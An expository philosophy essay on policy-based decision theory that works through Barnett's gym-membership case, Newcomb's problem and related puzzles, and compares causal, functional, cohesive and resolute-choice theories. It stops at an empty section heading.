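# Policy-based decision theory and the possibility of past irrationality

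## The gym membership case and the theories it tests

Decision theory studies what it is rational for someone to do, given what she wants and how likely she thinks the possible outcomes are. Most decision theories are act-based, meaning that they compare the acts now open to the agent and treat her earlier acts as given. A policy-based theory instead compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to each decision problem the agent might face. It prescribes the act that the best policy assigns to her current problem. Greaves' Gym, an example from a 2018 Oxford thesis, poses a difficulty for policy-based theories because the agent does not know whether she made a mistake a year ago.

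On 1 January 2018, an agent is deciding whether to buy a year's gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to her. In 2017, the gym offered a $100 discount to anyone who filled in a preregistration form stating an intention to join in 2018. Filling in the form cost nothing. She does not know whether she did so, and her credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that she did is p.

| | She preregistered (credence p) | She did not (credence 1 − p) |
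|---|---|---|
| Sign up | +$50 | −$50 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

With the discount, she pays $500 for a membership worth $550 and gains $50. Without it, she pays $600 and loses $50. If she refuses, she neither gains nor loses anything, whether or not the form reached the gym.

An act-based theory weighs the two columns by how likely she thinks each one is:

value of signing = p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $(100p − 50)

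Refusing is worth nothing, so she should sign when 100p − 50 is above zero, that is, when p is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two acts tie, and signing is permissible. If she has only a faint idea that there was a form, and her credence is 0.2, signing gives her a one-in-five chance of gaining $50 and a four-in-five chance of losing $50, for an expected loss of $30. If she half remembers posting the form and puts p at 0.8, signing has an expected gain of $30. She has to decide before she finds out, though the story does not explain why she can't ring the gym and ask.

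Last year's choice was easier, because the form was free and made a $50 gain possible. The best course of action across the two years was to preregister and then sign, so if she didn't preregister, she made a mistake. A theory on which she should carry out today's part of the best course of action seems to require her to sign whatever the value of p, even at 0.01, where her expected loss is $49.

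Samuel Barnett devised the gym case in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* (2018), his master's-level thesis for the degree in mathematics and philosophy at Oxford. He credits the set-up, in which an agent is uncertain about her own past acts, to a personal communication from his supervisor, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, but claims the gym scenario and its treatment as his own. His larger aim is to work out what decision procedure an artificially intelligent system might use, since other agents can read and copy its source code in a way they cannot with a person. There appears to be no published reply to his discussion of the gym case. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) covers much of the same ground with the same kind of diagram but does not cite him.

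### Expected utility and causal graphs

The sum above calculates expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and dollars can stand in for it in all the examples here. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she performs the act. According to all the theories Barnett compares, the agent should pick an act with the highest expected utility, but the theories differ on what "if she performs the act" means.

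The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he decides not to study. His mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whatever he does. If passing is worth 100 to him, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, then studying has an expected value of 80 and not studying has an expected value of 30.

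In the gym calculation, by contrast, p was the same in both rows of the table because signing up today does not affect last year's form. Barnett uses a standard framework from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a decision problem consists of acts, outcomes and states. States are the features of the world that the decision maker cannot control and that determine what each act will lead to. Barnett adds that decision theories disagree about how far the agent's control extends. The preregistration is automatically a state in an act-based theory, but counting it as one in a policy-based theory requires a justification.

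Causal graphs make questions of this sort more exact. Both Barnett and MacDermott et al. use Judea Pearl's version. Each node is a variable, such as whether the agent signs or how much money she ends up with. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable also has a table that lists the probability of each of its values given the values of its direct causes.

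To work out what an act would cause, the agent intervenes on the graph. She sets the node for her act to a chosen value and removes the arrows into it, so its usual causes no longer affect it. Then she follows the arrows forward from the act, recalculating the probability of every variable she reaches and leaving the rest unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as "do", so do(ACT = sign) means setting the act to signing.

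The standard illustration of the difference between intervening and observing is the Smoking Lesion. Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a certain lesion tends to cause both. Among people who have the lesion, and among people who don't, smoking makes no difference to the chance of cancer. A doctor who learns that Susan smokes has reason to think she has the lesion, and so to worry about cancer. But if Susan intervenes to set her own act to smoking, the probability of the lesion stays the same, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion. Similarly, a bystander who watches a stranger sign the gym contract might well conclude that the stranger probably has the discount, since people with the discount have more reason to sign, but the agent can't get herself a discount by signing.

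Causal decision theory, or CDT, is the act-based theory that ranks acts by the expected value of their causal consequences. In the notation of the graphs, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(ACT = a)) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, Cr is the agent's credence and U is her utility. Evidential decision theory, its main rival, replaces the intervention with an observation: it asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had done a. Susan should smoke if she likes smoking, according to CDT, and Barnett thinks that is the right answer.

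At the gym, whether the agent filled in the form determines the price, and the price and her act together determine how well off she ends up. Setting the act to "sign" changes only the effects of signing. Whether she filled in the form isn't one of them, so her credence that she did remains p. She has credence p in the outcome worth +$50 and 1 − p in the outcome worth −$50, and the formula again gives 100p − 50. Barnett agrees that CDT gets this case right, and in particular that what she ought to do depends on p.

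Defenders of CDT have a more general account of why an agent should deal with her earlier mistakes in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of judging an act. One counts it against an act if it stems from an earlier error. The other, called conditional rationality, takes the agent's circumstances as given, errors included, and judges an act by whether it is the best option in those circumstances. CDT judges acts in this second way. If the agent forgot the form last year, CDT treats that as a fact of her present situation, like the price of the membership.

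On a common view of options that the encyclopedia describes, the rule of maximizing expected utility applies only to things the agent can do at will and immediately. Preregistering and then signing is a sequence spread over two years, and on New Year's Day she can no longer adopt it. Schwarz (2020) lists a related constraint, that an agent's options should not contain information of which she is unsure. "Sign up" meets this constraint, but "sign up at the discounted price" does not, because she does not know whether the gym will charge her that price. Schwarz also argues that the constraint often conflicts with another, that options must be rich enough to distinguish all the available acts, so it is not a simple test. In the gym case the two constraints do not seriously conflict. Her options are to sign or to refuse, and whether she preregistered is part of the state of the world.

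### Why anyone chooses policies

CDT seems sensible in the gym case. The main reason to consider other theories is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969.

An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Some days ago, a psychologist predicted her choice. If he predicted that she would take only the opaque box, he put $1,000,000 in it; otherwise, he left it empty. In the version Barnett quotes, which replaces the boxes with a banknote and a bank deposit, the agent has watched him make two hundred predictions, a hundred about people who took the extra $1,000 and a hundred about people who turned it down. He was wrong once in each group, which makes him 99% reliable. He cannot see the future, and what the agent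 does now has no causal influence on what he did.

Compare the two policies that an agent might bring to this problem. Agents who take one box find the million 99 times out of 100:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Agents who take both boxes usually get only the thousand, and once in a hundred times they catch the psychologist out and leave with everything:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

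(MacDermott and colleagues also give $11,000 for two-boxers. The sum in their footnote leaves out the additional $1,000 that a two-boxer collects when the predictor errs, so it really comes to $10,990.)

The one-boxing policy is worth more even if the psychologist is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If he is right with probability q, the one-boxing policy is worth $1,000,000 × q, and the two-boxing policy is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − q). The first is larger whenever q exceeds 0.5005.

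Under CDT, the agent should nevertheless take both boxes. In the graph, the kind of agent she is influences both the prediction and her act, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box, but no arrow leads from her act to the prediction. Intervening on her act therefore doesn't change her credences about what the box contains. Let m be her credence that it contains the million. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × m, while taking both is worth $1,000,000 × m + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of m.

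This is more than a quirk of the formalism, because the reasoning behind it is very strong. Carlsmith (2021) presents it sympathetically in *Can you control the past?*, though he ultimately rejects CDT. Imagine that a friend can see into the opaque box, and you ask her which choice will leave you richer. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, she will tell you to take both. Or suppose that the predictor was your great-grandfather, now long dead, who was right only about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for your eighteenth birthday. You go up and see a thousand dollars through the glass. Leaving it there seems absurd. Yet even at 80% accuracy, the policy of taking one box has an expected value of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for the policy of taking both.

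One-boxers like to ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. Two-boxers have a good answer, which is that one-boxers are richer because the psychologist gave them a better pair of options. One-boxers typically choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller sum, while two-boxers typically choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the larger, so two-boxers make better use of the choice they have. Carlsmith observes that if a powerful being gave millions to everyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it might pay to acquire the belief, but the belief would still be false. Joyce makes a similar reply from the agent's point of view. The agent is choosing between N and N + $1,000, where N is already fixed, so comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000 misdescribes the choice.

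Barnett is a one-boxer, which by his own account puts him in a minority among philosophers, but he accepts Joyce's reply and does not think that one-boxing is shown to be rational by the fact that one-boxers end up rich. His own reason is that the agent knows, as she deliberates, that the prediction reliably tracks whatever she is going to choose, so it makes no sense for her to imagine choosing differently while holding the prediction fixed. In choosing to take one box, she also chooses to be, and to have been, the kind of agent who takes one box, and the psychologist was responding to what kind of agent she was. Barnett describes this as an intuition, and a two-boxer may not share it. She can grant that the prediction tracks her choice but deny that this gives her any reason to leave a thousand dollars behind.

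As Schwarz notes, it is uncontroversial that an agent who learns of the problem before the psychologist makes his prediction should bind herself to take only the opaque box, if she can. Binding here means turning her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. It is rational according to CDT because it causes the psychologist to put the million in the box. But once the prediction has been made, a CDT agent who has not bound herself will take both boxes and wish she had been the kind of person who takes one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise along these lines, according to which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but still irrational to one-box.

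Policy-based theories reject the compromise. On these theories, an agent should perform any act she would have been glad to bind herself to, even if she made no binding commitment. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who always behaves this way can get the benefits of binding commitments without ever having the chance to make one, provided the predictor can foresee her behavior. Calculating the best policy and following it thus has the same effect as using the automaton. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent will usually find a million dollars in her box, even without advance warning.

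Barnett names David Gauthier, Edward McClennen, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn as earlier philosophers with similar theories. He takes the word "policy" from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a policy maps observations to actions, by way of Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which discusses "policy selection" as a recent insight. Under functional decision theory, a closely related theory that Levinstein and Soares present in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), an agent should consider which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which physical act would. According to Schwarz, its defenders judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good the pattern is for the agent. Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, keeps the causal graph and the rule about looking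 only downstream, but places the intervention on the agent's policy instead of her act.

Moving the intervention puts the psychologist's prediction under the agent's control, as one-boxers wanted, but it may put other things under her control too. CDT holds both the prediction and the preregistration form fixed because they lie in the past and nothing the agent does today can causally affect them. One-boxers reject this treatment of the prediction, though almost everyone accepts it for the form. Yet the form seems a more natural thing for a policy to control. The agent herself filled it in or forgot to, whereas the prediction was someone else's act and depended on her policy only because the psychologist had studied her closely.

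## Why choosing the best policy seems to require signing up

The quick argument for joining the gym is that signing up today is part of the best course of action. Barnett raises the worry that a theory endorsing this argument fails to allow for the possibility that the agent acted irrationally in the past.

### Three premises

If a policy covers both the form and the membership, there are four policies to choose from, and only preregistering and signing is worth more than nothing. To get from there to a verdict about New Year's Day, the objection needs three premises:

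1. Scope: a policy covers last year's decision about the form as well as today's decision about the membership.
2. Compliance: when the agent works out what a policy is worth, she assumes that she follows all of it, including the parts whose time has passed.
3. Follow-through: she ought to do whatever the best policy assigns to today, whether or not she did the earlier parts.

Scope implies that she should choose among the four policies. Compliance implies that preregistering and signing ranks highest, with a gain of $50, and follow-through implies that she should therefore sign. Because p appears in none of the premises, this conclusion is the same whether p is 0.01 or 0.99.

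Take away any one of them and the argument fails. Without scope, policies differ only over what she does today, and there are just two of them. Whether she filled in the form becomes part of the state of the world again, and signing is worth $(100p − 50), as it is under CDT. (Barnett's own answer to the objection uses coarse policies of this kind.)

Without assuming compliance, she can still compare the four policies, but she has to allow for the chance that she has already departed from the best one. If she assumes compliance, signing is worth $50, while on her actual credence it is worth $(100p − 50). The difference is $100 × (1 − p), the discount multiplied by the chance that she isn't entitled to it. At p = 0.2, assuming compliance leads her to expect a gain of $50 from a membership with an expected loss of $30.

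Without follow-through, she can agree that preregistering and then signing was the best use of the two years and still not know what to do this morning. Signing was worth doing as part of a plan that began with preregistering, and she may not have preregistered.

Policy-based theorists have some reason to want each premise. Scope comes almost directly from the definition of a policy as a function from decision problems to acts, since last year's choice about the form was a decision problem too. Barnett also argues that agents choose their policies, against the objection that an agent has a policy but can choose only her acts. He says that a policy is just a collection of problem-act pairs, so anyone who can choose her act in each problem is in effect choosing a policy. But he then describes this as a choice between sets of policies whose members all agree about a particular problem, which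 is a much weaker claim than scope. On New Year's Day the agent can choose the pair for that day, but it doesn't follow that she can also choose the pair for 2017.

Soares and Fallenstein introduce policy selection by asking what sort of agent it would be better to construct, and someone designing an agent can reasonably assume that it will comply with its program from the first day. The gym agent asks her question halfway through, so she can't simply assume that she has complied from the start.

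A policy-based theory needs a premise like follow-through to connect the best policy with an act. Barnett insists that such a theory is still a procedure for finding the best act, and that only the way of evaluating acts has changed. If it only ranked policies, it would be compatible with the compromise that it is rational to be disposed to take one box but irrational to actually take just one. So the theorist has to keep some version of follow-through, one that applies to Newcomb's problem but not to every plan that someone has already abandoned.

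### Behaving as though one had precommitted

Barnett presents the gym as a counterexample to the more general principle that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one has precommitted to it. He thinks policy-based theories imply this principle. The best policy assigns the same act to an observation before and after the agent makes it, so when she makes it, she will do what she would have committed herself to doing.

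In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue for their theory from a principle in almost the same words. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full. Most people think the agent should now take everything, and both CDT and evidential decision theory recommend this. But an agent who followed either theory and knew of the problem in advance would precommit to leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent should leave it even without advance notice.

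They regard this as the same problem as Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which most people's intuitions go the other way. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so a CDT agent wouldn't pay, and the driver can tell that beforehand. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, an agent who would pay can expect to lose

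0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

whereas an agent who would not pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

The driver responds to what the agent will do in the city, so being someone who pays is enough to get the ride. A precommitment would have helped only by making the agent such a person. The gym, however, gives its discount to people who sent in a form, and a well-known habit of signing up for gyms on 1 January would not put a form in its files. The word "predictably" matters in the principle, and in the gym case nobody is making predictions.

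Barnett's claim that preregistering represents a precommitment in this example is also somewhat odd, because preregistering doesn't bind the agent to anything. She can preregister and then refuse to sign without penalty. She also wouldn't have needed to bind herself, because an agent who remembers sending the form will want to sign when the time comes. Even if she could have bound herself in 2017, she would hardly have committed to signing in 2018 with or without the discount. She would have committed to sending the form and then signing, which she can no longer do, or to signing if she had sent the form, and she doesn't know whether she did.

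So the gym case refutes the principle as it stands, if acting as though one has precommitted includes assuming that one took some earlier step. It does not refute the narrower principle that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do if the benefit of binding herself comes from other people's ability to foresee her behavior. The narrower principle is enough for the hitchhiker and both versions of Newcomb's problem.

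Yudkowsky and Soares would have trouble defending the wider one in any case. They give two further arguments for one-boxing with transparent boxes, one about the value of information and one about how much utility agents end up with, and they say that the other arguments get their force from the one about utility. In the gym case, that argument favors refusing when p is low. Agents with a well-calibrated credence of 0.2 will lose $30 each on average if they all sign and nothing if they all refuse.

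### Theories that reach back to the form

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) proposes cohesive decision theory, which satisfies all three premises more clearly than any other theory in this area. Meacham designed it for agents who would do well to bind themselves but can't. One of his examples is Satan's Apple, which he takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off and can't by itself get her expelled. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up at −9.

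Meacham's solution is to have the agent choose among comprehensive strategies. A decision problem, in his sense, consists of the agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her, and a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every such problem. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon is a placeholder. Depending on how one fills it in, the formula measures either what following the strategy would cause or what it would be evidence for. The agent should perform the act that a top-ranked strategy assigns to her present problem. In Eve's case, a strategy of accepting a hundred pieces and then stopping does far better than accepting them all.

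A strategy for every decision problem covers the 2017 problem about the form, so scope holds. CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with the strategy, so compliance holds as well. Meacham settles follow-through in footnote 34, where he writes that cohesive decision theory doesn't require agents to have willpower or foresight, or to have committed themselves to anything earlier. It applies to anyone with credences, utilities and a set of options, including someone who had never thought about the gym until this morning.

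The same footnote seems to offer a way to avoid this conclusion. Meacham responds to the worry that his theory ignores what the agent has learned by saying that strategies take her current credences as inputs. So one strategy might be to preregister in 2017 and sign in 2018 only if her credence that she preregistered is above 0.5. CDT would recommend exactly this, and Meacham's theory doesn't rule it out as a candidate.

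But it doesn't come out on top. Meacham doesn't discuss a case like the gym, but one can apply his formula to it. Suppose that the agent initially thought there was a 10% chance that her memory would fail by the New Year, leaving her with a credence of 0.01 in having preregistered whatever she had in fact done. Otherwise she would remember clearly. Now compare two strategies. Both tell her to preregister, but one has her sign whatever her later credence and the other has her sign only if it exceeds 0.5. On the assumption that she follows the first, she always has the discount and always uses it, so it is worth $50. On the assumption that she follows the second, she has the discount but fails to use it one time in ten:

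0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $0 = $45

The cautious strategy is worth $5 less. Cohesive decision theory therefore requires an agent whose credence is 0.01 to sign, even though she expects to lose $49 by doing so. If she initially gave no chance to being so unsure after preregistering, the two strategies are worth the same, because they differ only in a situation she never expected to reach by following them. The theory then permits her to sign or refuse, and neither this result nor the previous one is what one would want.

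It can make sense to follow a strategy that conflicts with one's current credence. Meacham mentions an agent who knows that a coin has landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet. Given what she knows now, the best strategy is to bet on heads. Her later self, who thinks the chances are even, would do well to follow that strategy, because it is based on information the later self has lost. In the gym case, however, the strategies are ranked on the assumption that the agent sent the form, and nobody ever had information that she sent it.

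Meacham seems to have seen the problem with compliance, though his example involves a possible future failure to comply. He describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink. He notes that one can assess a strategy by how good it would be to adhere to it, which leaves out the chance that she won't. In another footnote he admits that cohesive decision theory recommends going to the bar, and he lists this among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

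The gym is a harder case for him than the bar. A strict friend could tell the alcoholic to go to the bar and not drink, since whether she drinks is still up to her. But the gym agent's form was due last year, so self-control can't help now.

Soares and Fallenstein's policy selection gives a similar result, with a complication. Their agent finds the best mapping from observations to actions, then takes the action that mapping assigns to her actual observation. In their main example, a form of blackmail, a researcher has written a virus that would cost him and a wealthy AI system at least $150 million each. The system can stop the virus by paying him $100 million, and he will deploy it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so CDT recommends it. But the best mapping assigns "refuse" to that observation, because a researcher who foresees the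 refusal won't deploy the virus.

In the gym case, the agent's mapping would have one entry for observing that the gym is offering a discount to people who preregister and another for observing that it is New Year's Day and she can't remember what she did. If a single mapping covers both observations, and she evaluates it by supposing that she has followed it all along, the best mapping has her send the form and sign. If the problem starts on New Year's Day, she has only the second entry to fill in, and her having sent the form is a fact about her surroundings with probability p. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the set of possible observations is given and leave aside how to specify it, but whether the objection defeats their theory depends on how that set is specified.

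Soares and Fallenstein do consider an agent who missed an earlier step. Before someone copied her, she could have altered herself to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the copy, but she didn't. She and the copy now each have another chance to alter themselves. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each, and mutual defection is worth 1. CDT advises against the change because altering herself won't cause the copy to do the same. Soares and Fallenstein think this is a mistake, since the copy runs the same program and will make the same choice. On their view she can still get the benefit of the step she missed, whereas in the gym case nothing the agent decides on New Year's Day can get last year's form in.

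### Theories that leave the form alone

Functional decision theory comes in two versions, which treat the gym case differently. In the equation that Yudkowsky and Soares use throughout their paper, the agent intervenes on her decision function's output for her current input. Here, that input is New Year's Day with no memory of the form. Her function had a different input last year, and supposing that it returns "sign" for today's input doesn't change what it returned then. The form stays as it is, with whatever probability p her model of the world gives it. Signing is therefore worth $(100p − 50), and she signs only when p is high enough.

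A footnote adds that the authors prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole mapping from observations to actions. They say this version gives different results in certain dilemmas with several agents, but not in any of the problems in the paper. The two versions also seem to give different results in the gym problem, which has only one agent. On the preferred version, supposing that the agent chose a different mapping can change last year's act as well as today's, so the objection applies to it as much as to policy selection.

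Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, have a theory in which the agent chooses a policy but can't reach back to the form at all. It is an extension of CDT to an agent who repeatedly acts and then observes something. Her policy assigns an act to each possible history of acts and observations. The value of a policy at a given point, where h is the history so far and a is the act that the policy assigns next, is

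V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where the sum runs over the possible next observations e. The agent's model of the world, μ, gives each observation a probability, and u(e) is its utility. The last term is the value of continuing with the policy after the act a and the observation e.

The "do" applies only to the present act and later ones. Past acts are already in h and can't change, but they are evidence about a hidden state, which contains whatever the agent can't observe directly. This makes the gym slightly awkward to represent, since h is supposed to record what she did and she has lost part of that record. The obvious remedy is to put the form in the hidden state and give it probability p. Everitt and his co-authors let the modeler decide which uncertainties go there. With one choice remaining, the formula then gives $(100p − 50) for signing.

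Everitt and colleagues also consider a variant in which the agent intervenes on her whole future policy at once. They prove that this makes no difference to what she should expect to observe next, because interventions on later acts provide no evidence about the hidden state. Their agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She would buy a $300,000 contract that makes her pay $2,000 if she takes both, but only before the predictor makes the prediction. So choosing among policies leads to one-boxing only if the policy can influence something that has already happened. A theory that allows this must explain why the policy influences the prediction and not the form.

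Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice escapes for a different reason. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains it with an agent who can either take B now or move on to a choice between A and C. When all three are available she wants A most and C least, but once only A and C remain she will prefer C. A myopic agent passes up B to get A, but then chooses C. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes B. A resolute agent plans to get A and sticks to the plan. To do this she has to give up what McClennen calls separability, the requirement that the rest of a plan is acceptable only if it would be acceptable as a new plan.

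Resolute choice has limits, though it may sound like the kind of stubbornness that would cause trouble in the gym case. On Verbeek's account, a plan specifies what to do at every choice point the agent can reach by following it. The plan to preregister and sign therefore doesn't cover the New Year's Day choice of someone who skipped the form, because she didn't get there by following the plan. A plan also doesn't apply to an agent who never adopted it. Meacham draws this contrast with his own theory when he discusses Satan's Apple, where he says that rules like McClennen's oblige Eve to stop at some point, at least if she planned or committed herself to stopping beforehand.

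The gym agent would therefore be bound to sign only if she formed the plan in 2017 and sent the form, and neither is stated in the story. If she did both and remembers, she doesn't need resoluteness as a reason to sign, because signing at the discounted price is also attractive as a new plan. If she isn't sure, resolute choice as Verbeek presents it doesn't determine whether she should sign. He considers only choices under certainty, and he notes that we can reasonably expect a plan to remain acceptable only when the agent's information doesn't change unexpectedly. Her information does change unexpectedly if she forgets whether she sent the form.

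| Theory | What the agent chooses | Verdict at the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Meacham's cohesive decision theory | A strategy for every decision problem | Sign even at very low p, or at best permission to refuse |
| Soares and Fallenstein's policy selection | A mapping from observations to actions | Sign at every p, if the mapping covers last year |
| Functional decision theory, main equation | The output for the present input | Depends on p |
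| Functional decision theory, preferred version | A mapping from observations to actions | Sign at every p, if the mapping covers last year |
| Sequential CDT | A policy for present and future acts | Depends on p |
| McClennen's resolute choice | A plan, which binds her only if she adopted and followed it | Sign if she did both; otherwise no instruction |

### What to do after a breach

Someone who accepts cohesive decision theory might deny that this table counts against it. The theory ranks plans, and the best plan includes signing. If an agent loses $50 in 2018, it is because she acted irrationally in 2017 by the theory's own standard. Agents who follow the theory in both years always gain $50, so it seems unfair to count against it the losses of agents who followed it in only one year.

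Meacham is in a poor position to give this reply, because he has an excellent argument against a similar one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had defended standard decision theory by saying that only agents who can't bind themselves meet disaster in Satan's Apple, so the disaster doesn't count against the theory. Meacham answers that this amounts to saying the agents would be all right in some other situation, which may be true but doesn't excuse the theory's advice in the situation they are in. The gym agent could say the same. She would be all right if she had preregistered, but she may not have, and she wants to know what to do about it.

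The more basic problem is that even if signing belongs to the best plan, it doesn't follow that she ought to sign. Roderick Chisholm gave the classic example in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbors. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, but if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The best plan is to tell them and then go, but since he will stay at home, it would be perverse for him to tell them he is coming just because that is part of the best plan. Philosophers call his obligation not to tell them a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises from violating another obligation.

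Chisholm was making a point about deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation. In its standard form, if someone ought to do two things together, then he ought to do each of them. For example, "he ought to go and to tell them" implies that he ought to tell them, regardless of whether he is going. Follow-through uses the same inference to get from the claim that the gym agent ought to preregister and sign to the claim that she ought to sign.

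The parallel is close. The agent ought to have preregistered, and she ought to sign if she did and refuse if she didn't. A theorist who wants to rank plans can accept all of this by adding that, once the agent has broken the best plan, she should look for the best plan still open to her. Among the plans that don't include the form, refusing is better because it is worth $0, while signing is worth −$50.

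Unlike Chisholm's man, who knows that he isn't going, the gym agent doesn't know whether she has broken the plan. She has one obligation if she preregistered and the opposite one if she didn't, and Chisholm's example doesn't show how to choose between them. So she has to go back to maximizing expected utility, which means signing when p is above 0.5 and refusing when it is below. This is the CDT verdict, and she can reach it while still believing that rational agents follow good plans.

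However, the theorist has to be careful about which plans to rule out. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees that both boxes are full. If she considers only plans that fit with everything she has seen, the best one is to take both boxes, whereas the policy-based answer is to take one. So the agent should rule out plans that required something she failed to do, but keep those that conflict only with what someone else did in response to a prediction about her. Only agents who have done their earlier parts of a plan would then have to follow through. The hitchhiker did her earlier part by promising sincerely, so she should pay when she reaches the city. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem has no earlier part to do, so the restriction doesn't affect her.

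Barnett doesn't restrict it in this way, at least in a case he discusses just after introducing the gym. He takes the case from Derek Parfit, who calls it Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A man breaks into a woman's house and threatens to shoot her children one by one unless she opens her safe. Giving him the gold inside is dangerous, because he may kill the whole family to stop them from reporting his license plate to the police. She takes a drug that makes her wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer affect her, and he can see that she is less likely to write down the number, so he has nothing to gain by staying or killing anyone. Parfit thinks that it is rational for her to take the drug and that what she does under its influence is irrational.

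Barnett agrees about the drug but thinks that the later behavior, including letting the man drive off without recording his plate, is rational too, because it belongs to the best course of action. Barnett adds that a policy-based theorist would leave the plate unrecorded even if, by some miracle, she and her children had survived without her taking the drug. The ideal plan was to take the drug and not record the plate, so she carries out the second part.

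This is follow-through without any restriction, and it is hard to see what she gains from it. The man has gone, and recording the number would make the police more likely to catch him. Leaving it unrecorded was useful because the drug assured him that she would do so, but in this version she never gave him that assurance. Barnett can't say that the man foresaw her restraint, because Barnett has already said that the man lacks the predictive powers of Newcomb's psychologist. The agent even knows that she skipped the first step, so she is in the same position as someone at the gym with p = 0. If she should leave the number unrecorded without having taken the drug, it is hard to see why she shouldn't also pay full price for the gym without having preregistered.

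## Barnett's formal theory and its answer to the gym case

Barnett develops a formal theory before using it to answer the gym case. The theory, policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), ranks acts by the causal consequences of being the kind of agent who does them.

### How PCDT works

A PCDT agent starts with the same causal graph a CDT agent would draw, with nodes for her act and the outcome. The graph must also contain a node called POLICY, with an arrow from it to ACT.

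Every decision theory Barnett considers takes a decision problem and the agent's credences and utilities, and returns an act. He holds the credences and utilities fixed and defines a policy as the resulting function from decision problems to acts. For his purposes, the kind of agent she is depends on which policy she has.

If the agent faces problem D, the POLICY node has one value for each act a that she could do in D, rather than one for each complete policy. That value, written π(D, a), is the proposition that she is the kind of agent who does a in D. Complete policies that prescribe the same act in D therefore correspond to the same value, even if they differ on other problems. Barnett adopts this set of values "for now" and never replaces it.

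In the gym case, the four complete policies therefore reduce to two values on New Year's Day, "sign" and "refuse". These are coarse policies, which differ only in the act they prescribe now. The node would have four values if it used fine policies, which also differ in earlier acts.

To tie the policy to the act, Barnett stipulates that

Cr(ACT = a | POLICY = π(D, a)) = 1

so the agent is certain to do today whatever her policy prescribes for today. This is the compliance premise, cut down to the present act. It implies nothing about whether she did what she should have done last year.

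The expected utility of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π(D, a))) × U(o)

where the sum again runs over the possible outcomes o. The credence in the formula is the agent's degree of belief that being the kind of agent who does a would bring about o. CDT's formula has the same shape, except that it has ACT = a inside the "do". Since each coarse policy prescribes exactly one act in D, ranking the policies also ranks the acts.

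Barnett wants the node to stand for something physical, such as source code or an arrangement of neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares instead have the agent suppose that a fixed mathematical function, whose output is her decision, returns something else. Barnett objects that a function that returns "sign" for a given input can't also return "refuse" for it. Supposing that it does is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The supposition that the agent has different source code may be false, but it isn't contradictory.

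### The prediction, the termites and the form

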